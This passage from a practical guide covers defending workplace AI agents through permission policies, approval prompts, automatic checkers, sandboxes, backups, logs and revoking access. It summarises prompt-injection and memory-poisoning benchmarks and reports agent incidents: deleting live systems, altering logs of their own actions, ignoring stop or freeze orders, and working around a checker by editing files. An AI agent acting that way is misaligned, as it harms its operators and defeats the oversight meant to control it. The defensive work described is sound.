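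Li and colleagues compared ToolFence and CaMeL on four tests, again with Qwen3-max.

| Test | Attacks that succeed: no defence | CaMeL | ToolFence | Ordinary tasks done: no defence | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: instructions in what the agent reads | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 66.3% | 43.1% | 64.3% |
| ASB: includes false entries in the agent's memory | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 45.3% | 67.2% |
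| MCPTox: instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 44.4% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 40.1% | 61.1% |

On a sample of runs, CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an unprotected agent, and ToolFence took 1.6 times as long. The CaMeL measurements come from a competitor. The AgentDojo starting point of 21.2% differs from Progent's 39.9% because the models and attacks differ, so the table can't rank Progent against the other two.

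The AgentDojo row suggests the problem is solved, but in the AgentLAB row, attacks that unfold over many permitted steps succeed almost three times in ten even with ToolFence. CaMeL's 12.3% on MCPTox may arise because its planner treats the tool descriptions it reads as trustworthy. Most of these defences therefore require a trustworthy list of tools.

### A policy for the office assistant

The office assistant that had 24 leak paths can keep most of its uses under six rules.

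- It may search the mailbox, the shared files and the payment records. A search of the payment records returns only the supplier, invoice number, amount and status.
- It may write drafts to anybody. The program that displays its drafts and answers doesn't load outside images or show links to unapproved sites.
- It may send email only to addresses on a contact list that employees maintain and the assistant can't change.
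- It may send calendar invitations only to people on the same list.
- It may prepare a payment, using the account number already in the supplier's record. It can't release the payment or change the account number.
- Once it has opened anything private in a session, it can't search the web or open pages until the next session.

Any tool the rules don't mention is unavailable, including those that delete files or change mail forwarding. "Contact" has to mean somebody an employee has chosen. If it meant anyone who has written to the company, an attacker could qualify by sending an email.

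On their own, the obvious rules on drafts, email and payments leave half of the paths open, because an attacker could use an invitation or a web address instead. Each of the four outward channels is part of six paths.

| Outward channel | Paths at the start | With the rules on drafts, email and payments | With all six rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 6 | Closed | Closed |
| Email | 6 | 6, to contacts only | 6, to contacts only |
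| Calendar invitations | 6 | 6, to anybody | 6, to contacts only |
| Web requests | 6 | 6, to anybody | Closed |

The 12 remaining paths work only for an attacker who is a contact or has taken over a contact's mailbox. CaMeL's tags could restrict them further. If the tags allowed values from the payment records to go only to finance staff, the four paths that start in those records would no longer lead outside the company.

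Some useful tasks fail under the policy.

| Task | What happens |
|---|---|
| Answer a regular customer from the shared files | Works |
| Read about a competitor online, then write a memo from company files | Works in that order |
| Answer a first enquiry from a stranger | Stops at a draft, which an employee can send |
| Invite a job applicant to an interview | Waits until somebody adds the applicant to the list |
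| Pay an invoice that is due tonight | Waits for a person |
| Look up a parcel with the tracking number in an email | Fails, because web access has ended |

The company can fix the last one with a tool that accepts a tracking number and contacts only the courier. A firm that depends on new customers may find the contact rule too restrictive, while an accounts department dealing with the same 50 suppliers will hardly notice it.

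The payment rule belongs in the credential, so that the payment system itself blocks the payment. The contact rule can go into a checker like Progent, as a standing rule that applies before each task's policy. It should forbid sending to anyone who isn't a contact, and that ban will hold no matter what the model writes later. It should not be written as a permission to send to contacts, because Progent skips the task's own policy when a standing rule allows a call. An assistant asked only for a summary could then also email every contact.

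### Where narrow permissions fall short

The hardest tasks to limit are those whose steps nobody knows in advance. An agent told to "carry out the actions in this email" has to take instructions from what it reads. CaMeL can't plan such a task beforehand. Progent can widen its policy, but a genuine to-do list and a planted instruction reach it by the same route. Li and colleagues mention a website that emails the user a login code and asks for it on the next page. An assistant that ignores all outside instructions can't log in. Somebody has to decide whether to allow each new step, and how well people make those decisions is a separate problem.

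Hostile content can also do harm through permitted actions alone. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks in which a seller tricks the agent into preferring its product among several valid ones, because buying any of them is allowed. They also exclude attacks on the text the agent writes. A planted sentence can make a summary false, and an employee who acts on the summary does the damage. Tests include few of these subtler attacks. In the version of AgentDojo that Li and colleagues used, 524 of the 609 attacks required a tool that the task didn't need, and only 85 misused the expected tool.

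A model can write the policy from the user's request alone, without reading any hostile text. With each model that Shi and colleagues tried for this, fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded. But a vague request such as "deal with my inbox" justifies almost any permission. People aren't reliable at writing policies either. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits he hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system, and says designs that depend on ordinary users writing security rules make him nervous. It seems best for the company to write a few standing prohibitions, which it can test, and let a model write narrower permissions for each task.

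Refusals of legitimate work are the easiest drawback to underestimate. Surapani and colleagues want developers to measure these refusals along with blocked attacks, and warn that heavy rules drive employees to unapproved agents. A company can estimate beforehand how common refusals will be by running the checker for a few weeks while employees still do all the sending and paying, and counting how often it would have stopped something they wanted.

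## Approving actions, isolating the model and withdrawing access

The six rules for the office assistant leave an employee to decide whether to release a payment, send a draft to a stranger or add somebody to the contact list. These approvals protect the company only if the employee would notice a bad request. Many products rely much more on human attention because they ask the user to approve nearly everything an agent does.

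### What people do with approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company later put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people notice a harmful command when asked to approve it. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did nothing dangerous.

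The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. *Auto mode*, Anthropic's automatic checker, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the checker that did best, and published the result to justify making it the default. The testers were also guarding a project that wasn't theirs, so a developer with their own database at stake might check more carefully. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers' stakes were just as low at the start. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

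Developers' own accounts suggest that the problem extends beyond paid testers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was nearly as high (61%) among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without looking closely (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The sample isn't representative, and people may misjudge their own habits.

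Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of their 290 reports of damaged files. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. A request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script to run.

People did much better with clearer prompts in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, for example by reading bank transactions or publicly announcing that the user was travelling. Participants who judged every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested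 actions.

There were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain words, with the recipient or amount. More than a third should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many routine ones. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person might want $12 travel insurance they hadn't asked for.

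Yan also had a separate group set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked only about 40% of the seven actions. They had picked "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. Yan recruited part of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomized, but it gives no reason to expect people to set protective rules for themselves.

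### What an automatic checker catches

In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without a check. For almost everything else, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so a planted instruction or a persuasive excuse can't reach it that way. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. When an action is blocked, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person.

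Anthropic tested an early version of the checker on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker had identified the danger but had treated something the user said as permission. The checker also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, after which the agent usually has to retry once.

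Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the same system on harder cases. They wrote 128 requests, such as cancelling an old job on a shared computer cluster where jobs with similar names belonged to other people. The agent attempted 142 actions on things the user hadn't authorised, and 115 of them (81%) went through. Some were never checked. For example, when the usual command for cancelling a job was missing, the agent edited the file that listed the jobs, and the checker doesn't examine edits within the project. It missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it did examine. Ji and colleagues say their rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 17%, because they used an older model and chose cases at the edge of what the user had allowed.

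Suppose a company's agent makes 73 destructive requests a year, or one every five days. The table applies each of these rates to them.

| Check | Share missed | Requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| A person, as in Anthropic's experiment | 86.4% | 63 |
| Auto mode, on the same commands | 11.0% | 8 |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 9.5% | 7 |
| Both, as they overlapped in the experiment | 10.4% | 7.6 |
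| Auto mode, on Anthropic's 52 real cases | 17% | 12 |
| Auto mode, on the ambiguous tasks of Ji and colleagues | 81% | 59 |

The third row multiplies the two miss rates, 0.864 × 0.110 = 0.095. That is valid only if people are just as likely to catch a command the checker missed as any other, and in the experiment they were less likely to. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the checker blocked, about 15%, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, about 5%. The checker and the testers both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, or 10.4%. Adding an average tester to the checker would therefore stop about one more destructive request at this company every two or three years.

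The choice of test affects the result more than adding a person does, since the checker alone lets through between 8 and 59 requests depending on the test. A company whose staff give vague orders about shared systems is likely to be nearer the higher figure, at least with the version Ji and colleagues tested.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that a checker is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection. He doubts that any checker could stop a malicious software package disguised as a normal step in running a project's tests. Rehberger's later attack on auto mode supports his caution. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

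A company should leave routine decisions to an automated checker and ask people to approve only a small number of requests. It also has to make sure those people understand what they are approving, which is harder than it sounds.

### The Muse pickup

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new agent, Muse, manage his listings on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated the sale of a keyboard, agreed a price, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup for that evening.

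NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* bases its timeline on screenshots Robb posted. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a bad rating. Robb learned of the visit when Muse reported it late that night.

The first reports blamed the agent. The headline of TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* said Muse had given out the address without permission, though Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, wrote that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped. According to Mint, Robb later realised he had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, and had thought it would still check with him about offers. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) describes the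 setting as a standing permission for Marketplace messages. Meta said Muse hadn't breached its privacy controls, and promised to make the prompt clearer. The reports disagree about the price, with NDTV Profit giving a listing at CA$15 and Mint a $600 offer, though Mint also mentions a price display error.

If Mint is right, Robb gave permission without knowing how much he was permitting. A single setting, "Reply to messages", allowed Muse to accept an offer, disclose a home address and promise a stranger that somebody would be at home. A clearer prompt would help, but separate permissions for these actions would help more.

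Mint also reports that Muse runs in its own *virtual machine* (a software-made computer sealed off from others), that a separate system controls its internet access, and that it keeps a record of its actions. None of that could have prevented the visit, because Muse acted entirely through the message channel Robb had opened. Afterwards he told Muse to check with him before agreeing to a pickup, and Muse said it would, but it could still ignore that instruction, as Replit's agent ignored the freeze. It would be more reliable for the software to hold any message that contains an address or a meeting time until the user has read it.

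### The few actions that deserve a person

A request should go to a person if no rule can settle it beforehand and the action is hard to undo, commits the company to something or reaches somebody outside it. For the office assistant, these are the three actions already named. For a coding agent, they would include deleting live data, publishing anything outside the company and giving any account more access, especially the agent's own. The software can allow, forbid or automatically check everything else.

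The approver should see what the action will do. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, but only 3% of its permission requests. They may have rejected many plans as a matter of taste, but they were apparently reading them. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands and changes to live systems without a close look. An accountant approving a payment needs to read "Pay 4,200 to this supplier, whose account number changed yesterday" rather than a function name and its arguments.

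The people who would have to repair the damage, such as the head of finance for payments, should write the list with whoever runs security. An employee in the middle of a task is badly placed to decide, because the prompt delays their work. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned its prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. Employees should be able to make the list stricter for themselves, but only its owners should be able to loosen it.

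The files the agent works on also shouldn't be able to change the list, because an outsider may have written them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings can't start a session in auto mode or switch off the checks. The handbook also says that auto mode is now the default on every plan. A company that hasn't chosen a mode therefore gets its supplier's default, though administrators can set one for everybody.

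An approval step can fail unnoticed for months, because careful and careless approvers both accept nearly everything. A company can find out which kind it has by copying Anthropic's design, in which the software occasionally shows approvers a harmless fake request that they should refuse, and records their answer. By the rule of three, an approver who refuses 20 fakes out of 20 probably misses no more than about 15% of such requests. Staff should know that fakes exist, because the aim is to keep them reading the requests.

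The fakes can also show how many requests a person can handle. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who is reliable up to a set number of reviews and then gets worse. The simulation assumes that number, but a company can estimate its own by comparing how often reviewers catch fakes early and late in the day. Approvals that take only a second or two are another warning sign.

### Trying an action on a copy

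Approvers and checkers will still let some bad actions through, and isolation limits the damage those actions can do. It also reduces the number of approval prompts, because an action that can't hurt anything doesn't need one. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes a sandbox in Claude Code for this purpose. Commands that run inside it have restricted network access, and the agent can write only to the folder where the user started it. Anthropic acknowledges that such a sandbox takes work to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and that anything needing the network weakens it.

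A sandbox also lets a system run a command before deciding whether to allow it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system called Caper that does this, described in *Shall We Approve?* Suppose an agent proposes a standard command that cleans up and rebuilds a project. In one project the command deletes temporary files, but in another, with a different build file, the same command deletes the source code. A checker that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

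1. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and holds back the output.
3. Software reduces the record of what happened to a short report of the files changed, the protected files read and the connections attempted.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model allows the command, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it doesn't, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

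The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a user makes an ordinary request and the project's own tool also destroys a file. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks with no approval, 62.7% with auto mode (run with an OpenAI model as the checker), and 6.9% with Caper. Caper also wrongly blocked 2% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. When the same model had to predict a command's effects without running it, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones.

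The researchers wrote these tasks themselves. The results are weak evidence about auto mode as Anthropic sells it, because the checker was another company's model. No attacker tried to beat Caper, and a hostile tool could detect the sandbox and wait. The method works only while nothing leaves the sandbox. The test also included an older design that lets the agent see its changes afterwards and undo them. On a second set of tasks, that design led to harm slightly more often than having no approval step did, because undoing changes cannot recall a password the agent has already sent.

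### Blocking the network and separating live systems

A firewall or similar software outside the agent's control should allow connections only to a short list of addresses. The usual weak point is an address on the list that accepts uploads, such as the internal software server where OpenAI's agents left each other messages before the Hugging Face break-in. A server that supplies software to agents should allow them only to download.

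To find out whether the block works, the company has to try to get past it. Testers should request an outside page from inside the sandbox and try to upload a file to every permitted server, then repeat both tests after each configuration change. In daily use, the first sign of trouble is a refused connection in the firewall's records. If there have been no refusals for months, the company should check that the firewall still records them.

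An agent working on a test copy should also have no access to the live system. @IT, a Japanese trade site, reports that an engineer at Amazon Web Services used the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a small bug in a tool that shows customers their costs. Kiro had the permissions of a human operator. It chose to delete the live environment and rebuild it, which took the tool down for 13 hours in one of Amazon's Chinese regions.

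The test environment needs its own accounts, credentials and data to keep it separate from the live system. One stray credential can undo this, as PocketOS found, so the separation needs testing too. A weekly automatic job can request a record from the live system with the agent's credentials and raise an alarm if it gets one. Real customers' names in the test data, or a customer receiving a test email, are also signs that the separation has failed.

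### Backups and logs

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials can't delete or overwrite it. The simplest arrangement is to have a separate account copy the data, with a delay of some days before anybody can delete a copy. Neither the agent nor the employees who use it should have a login to that account.

How long to keep backups depends on how long a mistake could go unnoticed. Suppose an agent gradually replaces correct supplier addresses with wrong ones, and nobody notices for 45 days. If the company keeps 30 days of backups, every copy contains errors. Keeping one copy a month for a year would solve this cheaply.

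Backup failures usually go unnoticed because nobody needs a backup until something else has gone wrong. The reliable check is to restore one on a spare machine, time it and compare a few records with the originals. Between these tests, an alarm should go off if the newest copy is more than a day old or suddenly much smaller than the one before.

Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed logged or audited their agents' actions. A log should record the tool, arguments, credential and result of each call, and the name of anyone who approved it. The host or the service that carries out the call should write the log somewhere the agent can't change it, since some of OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions during the July incident.

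A log that has lost entries can look complete, so somebody has to compare it with a record that the agent's software didn't produce. For payments, that record is the bank statement. A payment on the statement that isn't in the log means that the agent, or somebody using its credential, has a way around the logging. Somebody also has to read the log in time. Muse kept a log, but nobody looked at it while the buyer was waiting downstairs.

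### Expanding access in stages

The six agencies advise starting with low-risk tasks, which leaves open how to go further. The online shop described at the beginning could first let its agent suggest refunds that an employee issues. If 300 suggestions in a row contain no serious error, the rate of serious errors is probably below 1%, and the shop could let the agent issue small refunds up to a daily total. The amount at risk at each stage is this total multiplied by the number of days before somebody compares the refunds with the orders.

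| Stage | Daily limit | Comparison with orders | Most the shop could lose before anybody looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent suggests refunds | 0 | Employee checks each one | 0 |
| Agent issues small refunds | 200 | Weekly | 1,400 |
| Agent issues larger refunds | 1,000 | Weekly | 7,000 |
| The same, with more frequent comparison | 1,000 | Daily | 1,000 |

A limit of 1,000 with a daily comparison exposes the shop to a smaller loss than a limit of 200 with a weekly comparison, so the shop should start the daily comparison before it raises the limit.

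An organization that gives its agents more autonomy can't count on its staff to add extra checks on their own. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without a close look, and they used no more safeguards than other developers. The survey can't show that one habit caused the other, but it suggests that the extra checks have to be part of the decision to expand autonomy.

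The agent should go back a stage when the supplier replaces its model or somebody adds a tool. Suppliers also expand access on their own schedule. In October 2026, for instance, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps. A company needs somebody to read such notices and decide whether to adopt the changes.

Expanding an agent's access most often goes wrong by accident, when somebody grants a permission for one urgent task and never removes it. Every month, the company can export the list of permissions that each agent's credentials carry and compare it with the approved list to find any that nobody decided to add. A limit that the agent reaches every day also needs checking, because either the limit is too low or something is issuing refunds as fast as it can.

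### Alarms that stop the agent

PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so an alarm for an agent has to do more than notify somebody. For the most serious signs, the software should suspend the agent's credentials first and then call a person. Good triggers are easy to count, such as ten times the normal number of actions in an hour, several refused calls in a row, or any attempt to change the agent's own permissions. An attacker could set off these alarms to stop the agent, but that does little damage if the staff can do the job by hand for a day.

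A decoy credential is a particularly useful alarm. It looks like a real password or token but gives access to nothing, and it alerts the security team whenever anyone tries it. An agent that searches files for another way in, as the PocketOS agent may have done, could well find the decoy. Legitimate work never requires using it, so there are almost no false alarms.

Alarms may fail to go off, which the company can discover by triggering each one every month and timing the response. They may also go off so often that staff stop reading them, as with approval prompts. A sign of this is a growing number of alerts that staff closed without opening.

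### Withdrawing access and rehearsing it

Telling an agent to stop doesn't reliably stop it. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. The company has to be able to cut off the agent's access at the services it uses, without relying on the agent to cooperate.

1. Disable the agent's identity, so that it can't get new credentials.
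2. Revoke the tokens it already has at each service, such as the mail server and the payment system. Disconnecting an app in the assistant's settings may not do this.
3. Cancel scheduled tasks, queued payments and any sub-agents.
4. Ask suppliers which credentials they hold for the agent, and revoke those too.
5. Replace every password or key that the agent could have read.

Some services accept a token until it expires, even after the account behind it is closed. If a token lasts an hour and the agent acts every two seconds, the agent can carry out up to 1,800 more actions after the closure. For a payment system, this is a reason to choose tokens that last a few minutes, or a service that checks the token with its issuer on every call.

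The company can check whether a revocation worked by trying each old credential. Any call that succeeds shows a gap, and so does any action in a service's records dated after the revocation. The time the company takes to decide to revoke access also matters, since the Drift theft had been going on for 12 days when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens. One named person on each shift should have the authority to cut off an agent without asking anybody, and shouldn't have to defend a false alarm afterwards.

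A rehearsal tests all of this together. On an ordinary working day, somebody who didn't build the system follows the written steps while a colleague keeps time and the staff do the agent's work by hand. The first attempt will often turn up an unlisted token, a report that depended on the agent, or an employee who has forgotten how to enter an invoice. It may also leave a task half finished, such as an order that the shop has cancelled but not refunded, and staff should be able to find in the log where the agent stopped. If the team can't finish the steps before the agent could do serious harm, the company should lower the agent's limits until it can.
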